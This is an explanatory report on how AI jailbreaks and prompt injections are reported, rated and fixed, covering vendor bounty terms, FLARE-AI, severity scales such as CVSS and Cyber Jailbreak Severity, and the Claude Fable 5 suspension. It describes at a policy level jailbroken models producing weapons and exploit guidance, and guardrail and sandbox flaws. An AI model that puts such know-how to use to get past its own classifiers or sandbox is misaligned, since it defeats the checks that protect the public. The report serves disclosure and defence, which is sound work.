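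Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) accept reports of conventional security flaws, such as ways into other users' accounts. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), all three exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content from any disclosure programmes they have. However, Longpre and colleagues found that Google accepts three of the four kinds of prompt attack it distinguishes, and sends content violations to other channels. Google's form does not allow anonymous reports, but it does offer a path to publication.

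### Jailbreak bounties and their confidentiality agreements

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Researchers apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and receive free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic grades their results using an internal rubric. Participants may mention that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed, or any details of the classifiers. Anthropic may store, share and publish their submissions indefinitely.

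OpenAI has run shorter campaigns, each for particular models. In July 2025 it opened its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) to applicants who wanted to test ChatGPT agent. The next round, the *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), took applications for three weeks. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the program's biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms as placing "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a confidentiality agreement.

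OpenAI also has a permanent programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. It launched on March 25 and excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). It accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold is sensible because an attack on a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The programme covers Codex, among other products, and SecurityWeek reports that it follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty with some additions.

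Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks is far more open. The company launched it on HackerOne when bringing back Claude Fable 5 after the US government's intervention. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Reporters may also tell other affected vendors about the jailbreak, but they are not paid.

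| Programme | Who can report | Payment | Publication | Telling other vendors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, security | The public | Yes | After written confirmation | Allowed for similar flaws in their products |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | Only with consent, even after a fix | No clear permission |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks | The public | None | Once both sides agree the timing | Allowed |
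| OpenAI, security | The public | Up to $172,000 | On an agreed date after a fix | Not while OpenAI works on a fix |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $25,000 for GPT-5 in 2025 | Barred by the agreement | No clear permission |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two jailbreak programmes. The government had just acted over Fable 5's cyber capabilities, so Anthropic had a strong reason to show that it had a credible process. The subject matter may also play a part. In its discussion of Fable 5, Anthropic repeats a long-held view in computer security that publishing vulnerabilities responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders learn what to fix. But a leaked answer about a biological weapon stays dangerous after the company repairs its filter, because nobody can patch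 the human body. That is a good reason to keep prompts and outputs secret, but a weaker reason to stop a researcher from stating, a year later, that a jailbreak existed and that Anthropic fixed it.

Researchers who won't sign an agreement can reach Anthropic in a few other ways. In early 2026 Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* offered a form for reporting universal jailbreaks that elicit information about biological threats. The page mentions no confidentiality agreement, reward or response time. Anthropic also takes jailbreak reports by email, but its security bounty terms and its disclosure policy give different addresses.

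### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a company's systems without permission can expose a researcher to legal action, so many vendors offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to pursue people who follow the rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes this promise to researchers who act in good faith, which includes avoiding other people's data and doing only what is needed to prove the flaw. They must also report the flaw without setting conditions, demanding money or making threats. Anthropic decides "in our sole determination" whether someone has met these requirements.

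The safe harbour promise is less certain for jailbreaks. In its policy, Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models from the vulnerabilities covered, but also invites people to email it jailbreaks. Someone who reports one can't be sure that the safe harbour applies to the testing that found it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same problem across the industry, because trying to obtain harmful outputs breaks the companies' usage policies. A researcher who joins a jailbreak bounty gets permission to test by signing the confidentiality agreement.

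The 2025 paper *In House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by 34 authors, proposes stronger protection. Two of them, Longpre and Appel, summarise it in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Under their proposal, a company would commit to taking no legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its rules of engagement, which would leave less to the company's discretion than Anthropic's wording does. They also warn that broad bans on "reverse engineering" or automatic data collection in terms of service can deter people from looking for flaws.

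A vendor's promise cannot protect a researcher who holds material that is illegal to possess. This matters most for sexual images of children, including synthetic ones, where keeping an output as evidence may be a crime. Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance on such cases.

### The argument that jailbreak disclosure is broken

Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave start their essay of August 3, 2026 from the claim that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it learns of it. If that is right, a jailbreak a researcher finds but cannot report leaves the public exposed to a risk the company could have reduced. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

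They identify three faults in the current arrangements. Many vendors offer no official way to report a jailbreak. Those with one tend to require confidentiality agreements so broad that the finder may never be able to warn a government or another developer. And each vendor grades reports about its own model, often by a rubric outsiders can't see, even though it benefits from finding that its safeguards held.

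One of their examples is Barton-Cooper's own report of a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He sent it to the safety address that the company's bounty programme gives for model issues. He attached screenshots of several extremely harmful replies, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

The example shows that a detailed report of a very serious flaw can go unanswered for at least nine months. It is still only one report to one company, and xAI could have fixed the flaw without telling the person who reported it. The essay suggests that fear of lawsuits may encourage such silence, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. That is plausible, but the essay offers no evidence that this was xAI's reason, and an outsider could not tell it apart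 from a shortage of staff to answer reports.

Reputation and contacts don't guarantee that a developer will fix a reported flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't commit to acting. Both have an interest in better terms for researchers like themselves, but Anthropic's own programme page confirms the main facts they give about confidentiality. Their claim that researchers outside the bounties have "no safe disclosure method" is overstated, because Anthropic has a public form for reporting biological jailbreaks. However, Anthropic doesn't promise a reply to those who use the form, and it would not have helped with a chemical weapons jailbreak or with another company's model.

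The essay asks developers for four changes that they could make at once:

- Confidentiality agreements should cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They should also allow reports to governments and to other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their grading rubrics and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
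- Reporting routes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share data about jailbreaks and ways to stop them.

The paper's longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse where a researcher would report a jailbreak once. The clearinghouse would check the researcher's identity, grade the finding by a common standard and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help the researcher publish, pay a bounty from a fund supported by the developers, and release statistics on how long each model's fixes took.

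Google has stated that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it relies instead on feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The repair of Claude Code's auto mode classifier offers some evidence for each side, since it stopped many, but not all, of the attacks that had previously got through.

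Even if Google is right about how long repairs take, reports can still help, because engineers working on a long-term solution need to know which attacks succeed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", and a legal form warning that submitting it may lead to no action. Neither tool had a place to explain the method behind a jailbreak, so Google would receive examples of bad outputs without learning how the user had obtained them.

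The stronger argument for secrecy is that publishing a flaw before it is fixed is dangerous. The essay concedes this and warns that criminals could use a published jailbreak to collect dangerous information from every affected model. In conventional software, an early warning at least lets users switch off the faulty program. Users of a hosted chatbot can do little to stop a stranger from extracting weapons advice from it, so publishing a working prompt early would mostly help attackers.

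The proposed limits on confidentiality deal with most of this problem, since prompts and harmful outputs would stay secret. Once the delay has passed, a researcher could still announce in general terms that a model has an unfixed universal jailbreak. This would pressure a slow vendor, but attackers would also learn that the jailbreak is worth searching for. The risk seems acceptable for many kinds of harm, but harder to accept for biological weapons.

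Strict secrecy may drive researchers away. In their essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that many comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, criticised the confidentiality agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. These comments don't show how many skilled testers stay away. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite Anthropic's earlier warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

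### FLARE-AI and the 2025 proposal behind it

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* also proposed a standard report for flaws in AI systems and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone affected. Longpre and Appel explain that researchers who find a flaw often don't know what to report or to whom. Some never report it, and others tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The proposed report would describe the system, the flaw, how to reproduce it and which policies it violates. For a flaw in a model's outputs, it would also state how often the bad output appears.

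FLARE-AI, which Longpre also co-led, is an open-source web form that puts much of this plan into practice. It connects existing organisations rather than creating a new centre.

To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and databases of AI incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports. Nine had some path to publication and eight coordinated with other organisations. The amount of information they requested varied enormously, as a selection shows:

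| System | Products covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Bugcrowd form | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| Anthropic's HackerOne form | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability form | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

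A short form is easier to finish but may leave out information the recipient needs. Most of the reporting systems collected only the model's name. Developers told the researchers that they also need its version and whether the reporter used it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Only CERT/CC and Google asked on their forms whether the reporter had published the flaw or planned to. Recipients consider this critical when deciding what to handle first. The researchers examined most of the forms in 2025, and Anthropic appears to have since closed the programme whose form they examined.

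FLARE-AI is meant to be as easy to use as the short form while collecting more detail. A researcher who has found a universal jailbreak that works on models from two companies, for example, would go through eight steps. In the first, she answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question would stop the submission and direct her to the proper authorities. She answers no, yes and no, so the form shows her the vulnerability questions and hides the incident questions.

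Next she gives her contact details, if she wishes, and selects the two affected models. She then describes the flaw and its likely effects, explains how to reproduce it and adds evidence. Based on the products she selected, the form suggests company policies that the flaw may violate. It also includes a question about her publication plans, so a recipient can see, for example, that she intends to publish in a month.

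In the last step, FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report. She can download it and send it herself, in which case the site keeps no copy, or have FLARE-AI deliver it by official email or a direct connection. If FLARE-AI delivers it, the system suggests recipients based on her answers, including the developers of both models, and she chooses among them. The system is designed to send developers the full technical details and public incident databases only what can be made public.

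FLARE-AI converts the report into the format used by CERT/CC, one of the possible recipients, and includes the affected companies, the planned disclosure dates and the state of coordination so far. The design treats a flaw that affects many systems as a case for CERT/CC's multi-vendor procedure. If CERT/CC takes the case, its staff can contact both companies and try to negotiate a single embargo, which the researcher would otherwise have to do herself.

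There is little evidence yet on how well this works. Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and CERT/CC. Security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They ran into vague terms and missing "unknown" options, which the team fixed. The team also changed the heading "policy violations" to "potential policy violations", because filling in the original section seemed like admitting wrongdoing.

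These sessions show that people could complete the form. Longpre and colleagues leave its effects on reporting rates and coordination to future research. Several recipients have promised to connect their systems to it, but this does not commit them to acting on the reports they receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome FLARE-AI as a first step towards their clearinghouse, but note that it is at an early stage and depends on the developers choosing to take part.

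### Flaws that several vendors share

When a flaw affects several companies, the terms of one company's programme can hinder reporting to the others. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic asks researchers to report separately to each affected AI organisation. OpenAI asks them not to share details of a vulnerability while it works on a fix, and mentions no exception for other vendors. The biological jailbreak bounties have the most restrictive terms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether a participant who has submitted a jailbreak to one company may report it to another whose model has the same weakness.

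The order of reporting therefore matters. A researcher who suspects that a jailbreak works on several models should read the confidentiality terms before submitting it anywhere, and ask for written permission to notify the other models' developers. The CVE Program's new rule against obstructive reporting terms is unlikely to help, because it concerns requests for CVE IDs, which jailbreaks seldom qualify for.

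Publication is also harder to time. If one company repairs its filter in a week and another takes three months, a detailed account published after the first repair would expose the second company's users. Longpre and Appel warn of this danger for flaws that transfer between systems, and it is a main reason for their coordination centre. CERT/CC has handled such cases in conventional software since 1988 by sharing reports under an embargo and publishing an advisory once fixes are out, so no single vendor can suppress the finding indefinitely. With content filters, however, the coordinator would first have to decide what counts as a fix.

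Developers can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its member companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In principle, a jailbreak that a researcher reports to one member could reach the others this way. But Longpre and colleagues found that recipients rarely pass reports on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to publish how much they use the agreement. Until they do, a researcher who has told one company has no good reason to assume that the others know.

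## Rating how serious a flaw is

A company that receives several reports about a safety tool has to decide which one to deal with first. For software vulnerabilities, companies usually start with the CVSS score in the advisory. The score suits a bug in a guardrail library fairly well, because the bug harms a computer, but it doesn't measure the harm the library was supposed to prevent. Jailbreaks had no agreed severity scale in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one was and a leading AI model went offline.

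### How CVE-2024-45858 scored 7.8

HiddenLayer gave the code-execution flaw in the Guardrails AI library a score of 7.8. Version 3 of CVSS calculates this score by converting eight judgements into weights.

| Factor | HiddenLayer's choice | Weight | Meaning in this case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack vector | Local | 0.55 | The malicious file has to be on the victim's own machine |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | The attack needs no unusual conditions |
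| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | The attacker needs no account on that machine |
| User interaction | Required | 0.62 | The victim has to load the file |
| Scope | Unchanged | None; it selects the formula | The damage does not cross into a separately protected system |
| Confidentiality | High | 0.56 | The attacker's code can read the victim's data |
| Integrity | High | 0.56 | It can change that data |
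| Availability | High | 0.56 | It can stop the system from working |

The first four weights describe how easy the attack is. CVSS multiplies them together and then by 8.22, which gives 1.83. The last three describe the damage. CVSS subtracts each from 1 and multiplies the results together (0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44). It then subtracts that product from 1 and multiplies by 6.42, which gives 5.87. The two parts add up to just over 7.7, which CVSS rounds up to the next tenth, so the flaw scores 7.8. Anything from 7.0 to 8.9 counts as high.

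Changing one judgement can change the score a lot. The Python advisory database listed the same flaw as exploitable over a network, which raises the first weight from 0.55 to 0.85 and the score to 8.8.

For sandboxes, the scope factor matters most. HiddenLayer's score would have been 8.6 if it had decided that the damage spread to a separately protected system. No flaw can score above 9.8 if the scope is unchanged, so NVD's 10.0 for the February flaw in Claude Code depends on treating the escape from the sandbox to the rest of the computer as a change of scope.

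### What the score leaves out

All eight judgements would have been the same whether the library was checking recipes or medical advice. An attacker who can run code on the machine could presumably also switch off the library's checks, but CVSS would score that like any other loss of integrity.

The omission is more serious when a flaw weakens a protection without damaging the computer. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, for example, used to treat unreadable verdicts from a content-safety model as approval. A scorer might reason that this flaw does not leak data, alter data or stop the system, and enter "none" for all three kinds of damage. The CVSS formula then gives zero, however easy the flaw is to trigger. Another scorer might count the wrongly approved text as a limited loss of integrity. If an attacker could trigger the flaw over a network, with no account and no help from a user, the score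 would be 5.3. Neither score would depend on whether the filter was there to stop insults or instructions for making a nerve agent.

CVSS works better for flaws in command filters, because these often expose files or let an attacker run code. In September 2026, HiddenLayer published two such flaws in Mistral Vibe, Mistral AI's coding agent. In one, the agent automatically approved many commands without applying the expected limits on which folders they could access. This could cause a loss of confidentiality, which is one of the impacts CVSS rates.

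Organisations can adjust a CVSS score to reflect how much confidentiality, integrity and availability matter on their own systems. Version 4.0 also lets a supplier note that a flaw could injure people, without changing the base score. These options help a hospital that runs a vulnerable server, but not so much when a public chatbot's filter fails, because the people at risk may have no connection to the system.

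### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos, its model with strong hacking abilities. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that within days US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. On June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from the model, including those living in the United States. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before.

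Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay in a security newsletter. The directive also covered Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a retrained classifier.

Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only verbal evidence. The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Both descriptions could be accurate, since a credible source can report a minor flaw.

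Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the same demonstrations. The company described the case as borderline and said it involved routine defensive work.

Anthropic's categories for cybersecurity requests partly support this. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities as low-risk if other models or tools can already find them, and as high-risk if widely available models cannot. Fable 5's classifiers block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, so someone who gets past them may obtain only an answer that Anthropic would have preferred to give. But the Amazon researchers reportedly also got the model to write exploits for the vulnerabilities, which Anthropic classes as high-risk. If that report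 is right, "routine defensive work" describes only part of what the model did.

People already knew that Fable 5 could be jailbroken. CNAS notes that Anthropic had reported a jailbreak by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, in the model's documentation. AISI had needed only hours to develop the jailbreak for single exchanges and days to extend it to longer tasks. In April, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, and the Commerce Department placed no export controls on that model. There may have been good reasons to treat the two models differently, but officials and companies had no common terms for stating them.

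In CNAS's view, the episode showed the harm of having no established process, because the severity of the jailbreak remained unresolved while a widely used model was offline. A severity scale alone would probably not have prevented this. Anthropic said it had heard only a verbal account, and nobody can score a jailbreak without seeing what it produced. A scale could still have narrowed the argument. If both sides had been expected to compare Fable 5's output with that of weaker models, the government could have asked for that test before June 12 or explained why the result didn't matter.

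### Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic said that the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. Quartz reported that Anthropic was developing a shared rubric with members of Glasswing, its group of industry partners. These partners included Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass, as well as Microsoft and Google.

The result was an early draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It rates a jailbreak on four axes:

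| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools can already do as much | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
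| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into an attack? | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much hacking knowledge the output replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. A jailbreak might produce excellent attack code but work only for someone who has spent years manipulating chatbots. Capability gain is lower if most of the outputs are wrong and an expert has to pick out the useful ones.

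The sum of the four scores sets the severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and works every time.

The calculated level is a minimum. Assessors can raise it if they think the rubric underestimates the risk, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

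- The jailbreak has produced one exceptionally dangerous result, such as an unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is otherwise narrow or unreliable.
- Nobody can repair the weakness soon, because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental in the model.
- The jailbreak becomes much more dangerous in combination with other unfixed flaws.

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java logging component that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and so the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the gain is zero, because the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it. The rating falls to CJS-0 even though the model's output is the same.

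CVSS rates the damage a flaw can do to a system that contains it, so Log4Shell still has the score of 10.0 it received in 2021. A CJS rating, however, needs a date because it measures what an attacker gains at a given moment. The ban on lowering a score apparently applies within one assessment and doesn't prevent a later reassessment of the jailbreak.

Discoverability also makes the rating depend on what the researcher does. A jailbreak scores zero on that axis while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and gets the full score once it is public. This reasonably reflects the danger to the public, but a company could cite a low rating as a reason not to hurry, even though the rating is low partly because the researcher has agreed to wait.

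If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could reproduce everything the Amazon researchers obtained, their finding would probably have scored CJS-0, or close to it, under the draft. Anthropic had relied on this comparison in its June dispute with the government, and then made it the only axis that can decide a rating by itself. The choice is defensible, because blocking one model does little good if an attacker can get the same help from another. But the government could fairly object that the scale favours Anthropic's side of the dispute.

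### How the other scales differ

By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as a CVSS-style system for new AI models that grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The fourth, discoverability, is missing, and the Forum may have dropped it or merged it with ease of deployment.

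The Forum's proposal also seems to cover jailbreaks in general, while Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks. A wider scale would give companies a shared way to grade biological jailbreaks, which they now grade by their own private rubrics. But it would be harder to apply, because testers can run attack code against a test computer and compare it with the output of existing tools, while they can't safely check whether instructions for a biological weapon work.

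According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, the Forum's information-sharing agreement covers jailbreaks. Member companies could immediately use a shared severity scale to decide whether to act on a warning from another member that day or within the month.

CNAS proposed a scale for government use, also with four axes. Two of them, universality and diffusion, resemble Anthropic's breadth and discoverability. A third, "unlocks", measures how dangerous the released content is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. The fourth, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for one exchange from those that last through a conversation or a long agentic task. A jailbreak that lasts for hours could let the model carry out much of an attack, instead of only giving the attacker some information in a single answer.

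The bug bounty programme 0DIN scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives weight to the number of models and vendors affected, which it calls the "blast radius". A technique that works on ten companies' models therefore scores higher. Anthropic's draft could rate the same technique as less serious, because each model adds less capability when nine others give the same help. 0DIN's approach would be more useful to a body that coordinates repairs across the industry, and Anthropic's to a government deciding whether to restrict one model.

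The broadest scheme is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security. It had reached version 0.8 by the summer of 2026. According to Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the project, it covers manipulation of models, data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and agents that pursue the wrong aims. Its first priority is a list of the main security risks of AI agents. The founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the US National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

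*Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, an August 2025 copy of the project's documentation, argues that a separate system is needed because CVSS doesn't adequately capture attacks that manipulate a model through carefully crafted inputs, and because the reasoning of AI systems can be invisible and unpredictable. The framework includes scoring rubrics, an implementation checklist and guidance on the environment in which the AI system runs.

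| Scale | What it rates | Main factors | Who maintains it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS | Software vulnerabilities | Ease of attack; damage to data and systems | FIRST, an association of incident response teams |
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Jailbreaks useful for cyberattacks | Capability gain, breadth, ease of weaponization, discoverability | Anthropic, with industry partners |
| Frontier Model Forum proposal | Jailbreaks | Capability gain, scope, ease of deployment | An industry body |
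| CNAS proposal | Jailbreaks reported to the US government | Universality, depth, unlocks, diffusion | Government agencies, if adopted |
| 0DIN's score | Jailbreaks | Models and vendors affected, range of subjects, danger of the output | A bug bounty programme |
| AIVSS | AI vulnerabilities in general, starting with agents | Severity, ease of exploitation, environment | OWASP |

Resilient Cyber considers fragmentation the worst possible outcome, in which every developer and regulator uses different criteria and security teams have to translate between them. That had partly happened by November. The scales for jailbreaks overlap enough that merging them looks feasible, but AIVSS measures something different, and combining it with them could make them all less clear.

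### Companies that grade their own models

All the companies that the draft names as Anthropic's partners sell or host AI models, and a company benefits when a jailbreak affecting its model gets a lower rating. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale controlled by such companies will face the same doubts as one that software vendors ran for their own products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same conflict of interest in how developers grade individual reports.

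Anthropic's ban on lowering a calculated rating gives some protection, but a company still chooses the four scores that go into the calculation, and a zero for capability gain ends the process. The capability gain score depends on which existing tools are used for comparison. If one developer releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, every other developer can cite that model and claim that its own jailbreaks add nothing. The claim might be true, but ratings would then fall across the industry while the danger to the public grew.

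Vendors often score their own software vulnerabilities, which works reasonably well because other people can check the scores. For example, anyone can compare the two published scores for CVE-2024-45858 and decide which is right. Developers could make jailbreak scores checkable too by publishing the score on each axis, the tools used for comparison and the date, without releasing the prompt or the harmful output.

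Someone outside the company would still have to see the evidence. CNAS wants two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency, to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other models and assess their severity. This would have dealt with Anthropic's complaint about verbal evidence. But the government was a party to the Fable 5 dispute, so developers may not accept its ratings as neutral. Resilient Cyber would rather give the scale to OWASP, the Cloud Security Alliance or the Coalition for Secure AI, whose members come from many kinds of organisation. These groups could maintain a rubric but would need a way to handle dangerous material before they could check individual cases.

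### Scores without context, and the history of CVSS

The same jailbreak can have very different consequences in different products. The newsletter Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's live systems without supervision. Anthropic's four axes don't distinguish between the two. The newsletter argues that a jailbreak scale should eventually consider what data the model can reach, what it can do unaided and what would happen next.

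How much this matters depends on who is attacking whom. In the Fable 5 case, the feared attacker was a user who wanted the model's help to break into someone else's computer. That user can choose whichever version of the model is most useful, so the safeguards on one company's chatbot barely affect the danger. In a prompt injection, the attacker turns a company's own agent against it, and the damage depends almost entirely on what that agent can reach. Anthropic's scale suits the first situation. AIVSS focuses on agents and their environment, so it should suit the second better. A company that deployed an agent and relied only on a CJS rating could badly misjudge its own risk.

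The usual reply is that a general score is only a starting point, which each organisation should adjust. CVSS has allowed such adjustments for years, but Resilient Cyber, whose author has written a book on managing vulnerabilities, says most organisations never made them and predicts the same for jailbreak scores.

Instead, they often repaired everything above a certain basic score first. This wastes effort, because attackers never exploit many high-scoring flaws. The newsletter cites research finding that choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. US federal agencies nevertheless set repair deadlines mainly by CVSS score for years. CISA has since issued a directive, BOD 26-04, that replaces this approach with a decision method called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC considers whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, whether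 they could automate the attack and whether the affected system is exposed.

Severity scores are still useful because they give vendors, customers and regulators a common starting point, which the parties to the Fable 5 dispute lacked. The mistake was to choose the response from the score alone. CNAS makes choosing a response a separate step after the assessment. Its options range from patching the jailbreak, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks for users, to cutting off public access. It also suggests helping likely victims strengthen their defences, which may be the only useful response if many models already have the same capability.

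Software security teams also have a forecasting tool that jailbreak responders lack. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability with a CVE ID in the next 30 days. It uses more than 1,400 kinds of data, some of it from companies that monitor attacks across the internet. According to Resilient Cyber, organisations that use EPSS to decide what to fix first can reduce risk as much as with CVSS for about an eighth of the work. Most jailbreaks have no CVE ID, and the best evidence of their use is in conversation logs that only the model providers can see. An outside body could produce similar forecasts for jailbreaks only if the providers shared information from those logs.

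## Fixing the flaw and checking that the fix holds

What counts as a repair depends on the flaw in the safety tool. The maintainers of a guardrail library can sometimes fix a flaw completely by correcting a line of code. A company whose content filter missed a harmful request can make the filter catch more, but it can't show that the filter will never miss another.

### What a fix is for each kind of flaw

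Developers fix a software bug by changing the code and releasing a new version. For example, in version 0.5.10, Guardrails AI stopped its library from running code hidden in a RAIL file. A tester can check the fix by loading the same file in the old and new versions and comparing the results.

An enforcement failure may also need only a code change, as when Anthropic fixed the Claude Code bug that left a network restriction unenforced. In other cases, developers must redesign the limit. Cursor had to require specific approval for hooks because trusting a project proved too broad a permission. The pattern-matching command filters in Adversa AI's survey need a different method of checking commands.

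When a filter misses an attack, the company can retrain the classifier on examples of the attack, lower the score at which it blocks, or add another layer of protection. If the filter runs on the company's servers, users see no version number. Anthropic warns that the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model may change as the company learns how they behave in use. A customer who tested the filter in July therefore can't assume that the same version is running in August.

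| Flaw | Usual fix | What users can see | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software bug | Corrected code | A new version number | Repeat the input that triggered the bug |
| Enforcement failure | Corrected code or a redesigned limit | A new version, or changed behaviour in a hosted service | Try the forbidden action by every known route |
| Filter miss | A retrained or stricter classifier | Often nothing, unless they download the filter | Measure the pass rate on many attacks and many harmless requests |

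### The retrained classifier for Claude Fable 5

The fix that brought Fable 5 back after US export controls is unusually well documented for a filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company trained a new classifier to block the technique Amazon researchers had used to make the model find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

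The 99% figure applies to one technique. Anthropic doesn't state how many attempts it made, or whether it used the researchers' original prompts or new ones built on the same idea. New prompts are a harder test, because a classifier trained on particular prompts may recognise those and miss reworded versions. The number of attempts also matters, because a classifier that blocks all 100 test prompts could still let through as many as 3% of similar prompts. A tester needs about 300 blocked prompts in a row to be 95% confident that the classifier lets through fewer than 1%.

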